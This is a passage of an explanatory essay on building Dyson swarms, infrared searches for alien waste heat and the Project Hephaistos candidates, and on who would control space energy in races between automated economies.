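The most promising remedy is to use less material. A film of 100 g/m², the weight of Binder's solar panel, would need only 1.3% of Mercury's mass to surround the Sun. Intercepting a thousandth of the Sun's light would take a thousandth of that mass. Machines could lift that much in about 12 years even if Mercury's surface were kept to 500 K, only slightly hotter than sunlight alone would make it on average. The swarm would intercept 3.8 × 10²³ watts, for a K of about 1.76. Waste heat is therefore a minor obstacle until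 the last stage of the plan, when it becomes serious.

Builders could also use asteroids, which shed heat more easily because they are spread out. The main belt contains about 2.4 × 10²¹ kg, enough to build a little over half of a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance, assuming 100 g of material per square metre. The post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes a reconstruction of Armstrong and Sandberg's model that tests asteroids and orbits closer to the Sun. Its author thinks it unlikely that anyone will take Mercury apart.

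### Other limits on a Dyson swarm

*Dyson Spheres* (2020) points out that collectors can't be arbitrarily thin, because sunlight pushes on them. For a dark sheet, the push balances the Sun's gravity at about 0.8 g/m², and sunlight would push away anything lighter unless something held it. A film of 100 g/m² is well above that limit.

They also shade one another. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) estimates the share of starlight that a swarm in random orbits captures as

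1 − e^(−τ), with τ = A / 4πR²

A is the collectors' total area and R is their distance from the star. Enough collectors to cover the sphere once would capture 63% of the light, and twice as many would capture 86%. Coordinated orbits would capture more, but the collectors would need to steer more often as their numbers grew.

Without steering, the satellites in a Dyson swarm would eventually destroy one another. Project Dyson (2026) summarises a study by the astronomer Brian Lacki, which found that collisions would wreck most abandoned swarms within a few million years, and one around a small red dwarf within four months. People or machines would therefore have to maintain a swarm for as long as they wanted its energy.

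A large swarm would change the Earth's climate even if nobody transmitted its power here. Collectors turn the sunlight they use into heat and radiate it as infrared. A complete swarm inside the Earth's orbit would block the planet's sunlight but send it about as much energy in infrared. The Earth reflects about 30% of sunlight and would reflect much less of the infrared. If the Earth absorbed all the infrared, it would warm by 27 °C according to the simple energy balance used earlier.

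A smaller swarm could also warm the Earth. If one captured 1% of the Sun's output without passing between the Sun and the Earth, the extra infrared would average at most 3.4 W/m² over the planet and cause up to 2.8 °C of warming with feedbacks. Designers could reduce this warming by pointing the collectors' hot sides away from the Earth, or by letting some collectors pass in front of the Sun to shade the planet. Collectors beyond the Earth's orbit wouldn't block any of its sunlight, but they would radiate part of their heat back inwards.

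### How much would AI labour help?

These schemes are at very different stages, and AI workers would speed up some of them much more than others.

| Scheme | Stage in late 2026 | What AI labour would change |
|---|---|---|
| Gigawatts of computing in orbit | Companies are building satellites, and single chips have flown | Cheaper satellites and rockets |
| Terawatts launched from Earth | Cost estimates and early designs | Many more rockets and launch sites |
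| Petawatts from lunar or asteroid factories | Paper studies | Makes the scheme possible |
| A Dyson swarm made from a planet | Exploratory calculations | Makes the scheme possible, but waste heat still slows it |

Robots could make launches cheaper, but only down to the price of the fuel. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that Starship could get a kilogram into orbit for about $15 if each part flew 100 times. At that price, launching enough satellites to generate a terawatt, at 100 W/kg, would cost $150 billion, roughly what the world spends on buying and installing solar panels in a few months. AI labour wouldn't shorten licensing disputes, make room in crowded orbits or stop satellites from polluting the upper atmosphere.

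Cheap labour matters much more on the Moon because keeping people alive there costs so much. Radio signals take about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, so people on Earth could guide robots there through simple work. For Mercury, the round trip takes between 10 and 24 minutes. That is too long for anyone on Earth to steer a robot arm by hand, so a factory there would have to find and fix its own faults.

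AI designers could work out much of a self-copying factory on a computer, but they would still have to test it in lunar dust, in a vacuum and through two-week nights. Each test might take months, and the first factories would probably fail in ways that nobody had predicted. If a 1,000-tonne factory were working by the early 2070s and capacity doubled every year, it could lead to Type I power in space by 2100. Surrounding the Sun with 100 g/m² film would take about 52 doublings from the same starting mass, so to finish by 2100 the factory would have to be running by the late 2040s and capacity would have to keep doubling every year.

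## Would a society that could expand this far do so, and who would control the energy?

A society that could reach Type I power might decide to stop well short of it, but rivalry between states or companies would make that decision hard to stick to. Astronomers have found no alien civilisation that expanded on a huge scale, although this is weak evidence of what people would do. Whoever automated production first could control most of the energy, because if output doubled every year, a five-year lead would mean producing 32 times as much as a rival.

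### Ten futures a thousand years ahead

*Projections of Earth's technosphere* describes ten ways human society might look in a thousand years. Haqq-Misra and colleagues wanted to give astronomers more to look for around other stars than civilisations that never stop growing.

The researchers combined 16 possible economic, political and social systems with 360 sets of technological features, which made 5,760 futures. They then removed combinations that seemed to contradict themselves, such as a single ruler in a society without hierarchy. Claude drafted arguments for and against each pairing, and the researchers corrected its mistakes and made the decisions. This left 33 futures, which they cut to ten by dropping those whose technology didn't fit their culture and merging similar ones.

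Four of the ten are still growing, three have levelled off above today's energy use, two have settled down after a collapse, and one swings between growth and collapse. The table converts their energy figures to average power.

| Scenario | What the world is like | Power | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Brother is Watching | One ruler rations scarce resources | 60 TW | 0.12% |
| Wild West | Rivals compete for scarce resources | 250 TW | 0.26% |
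| Sword of Damocles | Fragile technology keeps everyone alive | 600 TW | 0.35% |
| Deus Ex Machina | AI leaves Earth and fills the solar system | 300 PW | 0.98% |
| Golden Age | Everyone has plenty, and power is shared | 25 TW | Stable |
| Transhumanism | People redesign themselves and Earth's living things | 100 TW | Stable |
| Out of Eden | Supporters of technology move to space | 60 TW | Stable |
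| Living with the Land | People farm with simple tools | 1 TW | Stable after collapse |
| Restoration | People repair nature with simple technology | 10 TW | Stable after collapse |
| Ouroboros | A small elite rules through booms and collapses | 60 TW | Oscillates |

Of the ten futures, only the AI civilisation passes Type I, and only its growth comes close to the 1% a year that Kardashev assumed. Haqq-Misra and colleagues call all ten plausible but decline to say which are more probable. They also warn against reading anything into how often a feature appears, so one case in ten doesn't imply a 10% chance of such growth. They checked whether the parts of each future fit together, which is a looser test than whether physics allows it, so the AI future can include ships that travel faster than light.

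The energy figures also assume that every inhabitant uses 75 billion joules a year, or about 2,400 watts, which is close to today's world average. Energy use can therefore grow only if the population does, and the AI civilisation reaches 300 PW by having 200 trillion members. This method excludes much of what an automated economy might do, such as running a thousand times as many factories with today's population.

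The exercise does show that there is no contradiction in a technological society that stops growing. Kardashev saw no reason for growth to slow much, but these scenarios include several. All three societies that levelled off without collapsing combine abundance with widely shared power, while three of the four growing ones have scarce resources and one or a few rulers. Haqq-Misra and colleagues chose which combinations to keep, so this pattern isn't evidence of cause and effect. Still, it is reasonable to guess that people stop expanding when they have enough and don't fear their rivals.

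### Searching for waste heat

If civilisations often grew to Type II or III, astronomers should be able to find some. The physicist Freeman Dyson pointed out in 1960 that a civilisation capturing its star's light would have to radiate the energy away as infrared. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* considers a cool star whose inhabitants turn 15% of its light into heat at about −18 °C. At long infrared wavelengths, the star would look nearly 600 times brighter than normal.

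Early searches for Dyson spheres were small. *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018) lists one that found no nearly complete spheres around 545 Sun-like stars within about 80 light-years, and another that found no good candidates among 11,000 infrared sources. A 1999 search of 137 galaxies found none missing more than 75% of its starlight.

The sample grew after 2010, when NASA's WISE satellite mapped the whole sky in infrared. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* covered about 100,000 galaxies from the WISE data. None turned more than 85% of its starlight into waste heat. Fifty emitted enough infrared that the figure could be above 50%, but dust also absorbs starlight and gives it off as infrared. The fifty include Arp 220, a galaxy well known for its dust.

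In *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026) looked for smaller amounts of heat in 19,617 galaxies. They found that a typical one could emit waste heat at 300 K equal to at most 1.8% of the Milky Way's starlight. They also conclude that at most 0.016% of nearby galaxies could be emitting waste heat equal to 21% or more of the Milky Way's starlight. The 0.016% limit comes from a standard rule that if a fraction f of galaxies had such civilisations, the chance of seeing none in N galaxies would be about e^(−fN), which falls to 5% when f is 3/N.

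The 0.016% limit is too strict, because a galaxy with such a civilisation could never have counted as a detection. Huang and colleagues include in N only galaxies too faint in infrared to be giving off that much waste heat. They exclude brighter galaxies, which make up about 5% of the sample at the 21% level. Dust probably explains the brightness of these galaxies, but the survey rules out such civilisations only in the other 95%.

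The limits on how many individual stars could have Dyson spheres are tighter for nearby stars than for distant ones. *Project Hephaistos I* (2022) considers Dyson spheres that are 90% complete and radiate at 300 K. It finds that at most about five of 270,000 stars within about 330 light-years could have one, compared with up to 230,000 of 290 million stars within 16,000 light-years. The second limit is looser mainly because the WISE space telescope can't detect faint infrared sources that far away.

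### What happened to the Dyson sphere candidates

In 2024 the same project searched about five million stars for partial Dyson spheres and found seven candidates (*Project Hephaistos*, 2024). All seven were red dwarfs (small, cool stars) that gave off far more infrared than expected and showed no sign of being young and dusty. The team later added three more candidates.

Most of the ten candidates now have a more ordinary explanation. WISE's images are so blurred that a star and a distant galaxy up to several arcseconds apart in the sky look like one object (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, compared each star's position with the centre of the infrared light and searched sharper images for other objects. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026),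 in *Project Hephaistos*, observed candidates D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope.

| Candidate | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| A | A nearby radio source suggests a background galaxy |
| B and C | Strong evidence that another object supplies the infrared |
| D and E | Webb shows a background galaxy about one arcsecond from each star |
| F and I | No obvious sign of another object |
| G | Radio telescopes found an active galaxy more than five arcseconds away |
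| H and J | Marginal evidence of another object |

Candidates F and I are still open, but there is little reason for hope, because D and E had also shown no obvious contamination in the older data before Webb found a galaxy beside each.

The 2024 search underestimated the chance of such alignments. About one star in 80,000 should have a suitable galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds. The team applied this rate only to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at long wavelengths, which gives two or three chance alignments. But as Zackrisson and colleagues explain, WISE may have detected some of those stars only because a galaxy behind them made them look brighter. Applying the rate to all five million stars gives about 60 alignments. That is too many, since other checks would have caught most of them, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the starting sample.

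*Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures around Gaia-2MASS-selected stars?* (2024) notes that a similar search by Contardo and Hogg also found old stars with extra infrared light, and that this light had plausible natural explanations.

### Why finding nothing is weak evidence about people

These searches can detect only enormous energy use. A Type I civilisation near a Sun-like star would add less than a ten-billionth to the star's output. Humanity could increase its energy use 500-fold, or many thousandfold, and anyone using the same methods would still not detect us. The null results therefore have almost no bearing on whether civilisations reach Type I.

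They are more relevant to Types II and III, but only if there were civilisations to observe. Suppose that technological societies arose in n of the surveyed galaxies early enough to spread, and that each had a chance p of filling its galaxy with solar collectors. By the rule above, finding no such galaxies means p is probably below 3/n. Nobody knows n, and the conclusion depends on it, because such expansion is very rare if n is 10,000 but could still be the usual outcome if n is two or three.

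Some scientists think the silence is more informative than that. At a tenth of the speed of light, a ship could cross the Milky Way in about a million years, and the Earth is 4.5 billion years old. Michael Hart and Frank Tipler used similar reasoning to argue that humanity is alone, since otherwise somebody would have arrived. *The Search for Technosignatures* replies that people have barely looked for alien probes. That is a good answer about probes, but it is less convincing for galaxy-wide waste heat because astronomers have looked for that in about 100,000 galaxies.

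Even if n were large, we couldn't tell from the silence why nobody expanded. Civilisations might have chosen restraint, found ways to do more with less energy, or destroyed themselves, and these explanations have very different implications for humanity.

### Reasons to stop

People may have enough energy without expanding this far. Haqq-Misra and colleagues assume that each person uses 75 billion joules a year, a figure from research on how much energy a person needs to live well today. For 8.3 billion people, that is 20 TW, so the present supply would be enough if shared equally. Binder's estimate suggests that giving everyone the life of a wealthy American would take a few hundred terawatts, or a few per cent of Type I.

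Satiation is a convincing reason to expect household energy demand to level off, since a person can use only so many rooms. It is less convincing for computing, because a person might want any number of AI assistants. Efficiency is also a weak reason to expect computing's energy demand to level off, since computers have become vastly more efficient since 1950 and people have responded by doing far more calculations.

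Ecological economists argue that growth is a bad goal in itself. Rollo (2026), in *Growth mania is fueling dangerous advances in AI*, says that the pursuit of growth has damaged the living world people depend on, and has now led a few technology companies to gamble with humanity's future without its consent. The ecological objection is strong on Earth, where a petawatt of solar power would take up a sixth of the land, but much weaker for lifeless asteroids. The objection about consent applies anywhere, because a decision to build on a planetary scale would affect billions of people who had no say in it.

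A society could also limit its energy use deliberately, as many now protect forests they could profitably cut down. But the limit would have to cover nearly everyone. If groups with 99% of the world's output stopped growing and the rest doubled their output every year, the smaller group would produce more than everyone else combined in less than seven years.

### Two states in a race

In Binder's article, a fully automated economy that reinvests everything doubles in about a year, while one that reinvests half and consumes the rest takes 20 months. If two states start with equal output and make these two choices, the one that reinvests everything has 2^(0.4t) times the output of the other after t years.

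| Years | Output of the state that reinvests everything | Output of the state that reinvests half | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 2.5 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 5 | 32 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 64 | 16 |

After five years, the people of the second state consume four times as much as their whole economy produced at the start. But if war came, their rival could make four times as many weapons as they could, even if they put everything they made into weapons. A government that feared this would probably reinvest more than its people wanted, and its rival would have the same fear.

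On Earth, the race would soon run into shared limits. If each state began with 4 TW, the faster one would use a petawatt after eight years and the slower one about 110 TW. If the petawatt came from fuels, its heat would warm the whole planet, so the slower state would have a direct interest in stopping the faster one. Land for solar panels would also run short. These limits would let the slower state catch up, unless the leader had already moved its industry into space.

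### Could an agreement hold?

Binder concludes that someone would go ahead with automated industry. A ban would have to cover every country that could build or import the robots, and any country that broke it would be far richer within a few years.

A small country that broke the ban would be a less immediate threat than this suggests. If it started with 1% of world output and doubled its output every year, it would have about 4% after two years. If the others then began growing at the same rate, it would stay near that share and come nowhere close to dominating them. But the others couldn't respond at once. An economy that had banned the robots would need about four years to double its electricity supply, and in that time the small country would have grown another 16-fold.

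An agreement to grow slowly might therefore last longer than a complete ban. Each member would keep a working automated industry and could speed up if another cheated. In the two-state example, a state that secretly switched from reinvesting half to reinvesting everything would be 15% ahead after six months and 32% ahead after a year, so inspectors would have some time to notice.

Any country with satellites could see solar farms covering millions of square kilometres. AI software and factory designs would be much easier to hide, so a state could secretly prepare to expand, even if others would see the expansion itself. Factories on the far side of the Moon would also be harder to inspect.

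Making restraint last is the greater problem. An agreement with a 1% chance of collapsing each year would have only a 37% chance of lasting a century. Because expansion needs to begin only once, every generation of leaders would have to renew a treaty that restrains it.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes, however fast they grow. But if growth accelerates, the leader reaches the faster stages first and pulls further ahead. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (Davidson, 2025) considers how a country that led in AI could produce more than 99% of the world's output in this way. Without attacking anyone, that country might gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to let it dominate the world completely.

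The acceleration described earlier could turn a one-year head start into a large lead. If the first doubling takes a year and the pace doubles after every three doublings, a country completes nine doublings in five and a quarter years. An equal country that starts a year later has completed only five and a half by then. The leader is 11 times as large at that point, compared with twice as large if both had doubled steadily every year.

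The analysis deliberately leaves out whether other countries would use force to prevent this. Forethought, which published it, says the leader would succeed only if it tried hard, which might mean keeping its best technology at home and giving up profitable trade. A reader argues in a comment that even a small nation could do it with a large enough head start, if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. Those conditions would be hard to meet, because other countries would have a strong reason to do both.

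Economic models of automation support the worry about inequality between countries, though not about domination. *Automation and Growth Patterns in an Open Economy* (Momoda, Ogawa and Shimizu, 2024) models two countries and finds that whenever one can grow forever by automating every task, the other cannot. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) presents a more hopeful model, in which poorer economies follow the leaders with a fixed delay.

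A fixed delay creates a much larger gap in output when growth is fast, though. A country five years behind the leader produces about 10% less if the leader grows by 2% a year, and 97% less if the leader doubles its output every year. Its people would still reach the leader's present living standard in five years, so the delay might hardly matter for their welfare, but it would matter a lot in a war. Past delays have been much longer. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth after AI* reports that income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today.

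Democracies might also lose a lead in AI. In a Forethought podcast, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments would have an advantage in building industry quickly. One listener objects that a central planner, even with very capable AI, would struggle to learn what people want without market prices. That would be a serious handicap in making consumer goods but a small one in making drones.

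The podcast also suggests that twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year lead in technology. This is roughly true of today's economy, where output per person takes about that long to double and better technology causes much of the growth. It wouldn't be true if an automated economy had twice the GDP only because it had built twice as many of the same machines.

A company could try to outgrow the rest of the world by selling its second-best AI and keeping the best for itself. Rivals would then be unable to catch up by buying the best AI, however much money they had. But the company would need land, permits and protection, which depend on a government that could tax it, break it up or take it over. The government would also depend on the company's machines, and that dependence would become the more important of the two once those machines included the government's weapons.

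### Governments that don't need their citizens

Governments have long needed people to pay taxes and fight. Binder argues that this gives citizens power over their rulers, and that full automation would remove it. A state that owned automated factories could fund and defend itself without its people's cooperation. Binder writes that full automation "could make every state a petrostate." Petrostates are the nearest existing cases, because their rulers live on oil revenue and can ignore the public.

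Oil wealth doesn't always have this effect. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions when the oil was discovered. That suggests citizens would have a better chance of keeping votes, courts and a share in the ownership of machines if they secured them before automation than of winning them afterwards. However, unlike Norway's rulers, an automated state might not need human soldiers.

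Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar case for acting early. It warns that events could move too fast for institutions that rely on long deliberation and trial and error. It also argues that superintelligent AI couldn't be relied on to arrange some things later, such as agreements to share power after AGI. The reasoning is sound, because people can agree more easily to share power before they know who will have it.

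### Who owns sunlight in space?

Countries already control the land on Earth where solar panels could stand, but they don't control space, where there is vastly more sunlight to collect. The first country to build in space on a large scale could capture far more sunlight than all other countries receive on Earth, even if its own share of the Earth's sunlight is small.

The main law governing space is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 countries have joined, including the United States, Russia and China. It makes space free for all countries to use and forbids them from claiming territory there, whether by declaring sovereignty or by occupying it. Governments are responsible for what their companies do in space and must show "due regard" for the interests of other countries.

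The Outer Space Treaty doesn't clearly settle who owns resources extracted in space. A 2015 American law lets US citizens own what they extract from asteroids and other bodies, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, a set of principles that the United States launched in 2020, also state that extracting resources isn't in itself a claim to territory. The Moon Agreement of 1979 instead calls the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, but fewer than 20 countries have joined it, and none of the three largest space powers has.

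Sunlight is even harder to fit into these rules. A few thousand satellites would leave plenty of light and room for everyone else, so they raise no question of ownership. But a swarm that captured a tenth of the Sun's output would leave less for everyone further out and fill many of the best orbits. That looks like appropriation by use, which the treaty forbids, but the treaty sets no threshold and no court has ruled on one. The treaty also provides no way to enforce a ruling against a country with most of the world's industry.

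Governments could agree on shares of the energy in advance, as they already coordinate radio frequencies and positions in geostationary orbit. This might be easier now, while the energy is worth nothing to anyone, than after one of them starts collecting it.

### What the energy would be for

Material comfort for everyone would take only a few per cent of Type I power, so computing is the most likely main use of the energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If engineers could match its efficiency, Type I power would support 500 trillion artificial minds, or 60,000 for each person alive today. Unless these minds could feel, they would be valuable only for what they did for others. If they could feel, their welfare would matter more than anything else about the expansion, and it would matter a great deal who created them and why.

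Settling other stars would need large amounts of energy for a short time. Armstrong and Sandberg's intergalactic probes would use only about six hours of the Sun's output, so a civilisation with that aim would need to build a Dyson swarm but wouldn't need to run it for long.

### Expand early or wait?

Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* makes the best-known argument for expanding, which is that stars are burning energy that could support people, so fewer people will ever live if settlement is delayed. Bostrom estimates that each second of delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies loses about 10¹⁴ potential lives, assuming each star could support ten billion people.

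Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed. The stars will last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would waste only about 1% of their potential, or less. Reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of that length. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord adds that the expansion of the universe reduces the number of galaxies we could reach by only about one part in five billion each year. Ord recommends making humanity safe first and then reflecting at length on what kind of future to build.

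Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković made a more extreme argument for waiting in 2017, when they proposed that advanced civilisations might be dormant. Erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, so a civilisation that saved its energy until the universe had cooled could do vastly more computing with it. Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that this argument rests on a misunderstanding of the physics, and that a civilisation could get the same benefit without waiting. If they are right, dormancy brings no benefit, but a civilisation would still lose very little by waiting a few centuries out of caution.

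Some critics don't count the unlived lives in Bostrom's calculation as a loss. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued in the 1970s that morality requires us to make people happy but not to create more happy people. On that view, a person who never exists loses nothing, so expansion would have to be justified by its benefits to people who will exist anyway.

Others think that expansion would be dangerous even if more lives were a good thing. In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney warns that the technology for moving asteroids could also aim them at Earth, and that distant settlements could become military rivals. In *Space Colonization and Suffering Risks* (2018), Phil Torres argues that settlements separated by light-years could neither share a government nor trust each other, so they might fight endless wars. However, self-sufficient settlements could survive a disaster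 that destroyed life on Earth. They would offer more protection against an asteroid or a pandemic than against hostile AI that could follow them.

By Bostrom's figures, spending a century deciding who should control the energy, and for what purpose, would sacrifice almost nothing. But a government could not safely wait that long if it expected its rival's capacity to double every year.
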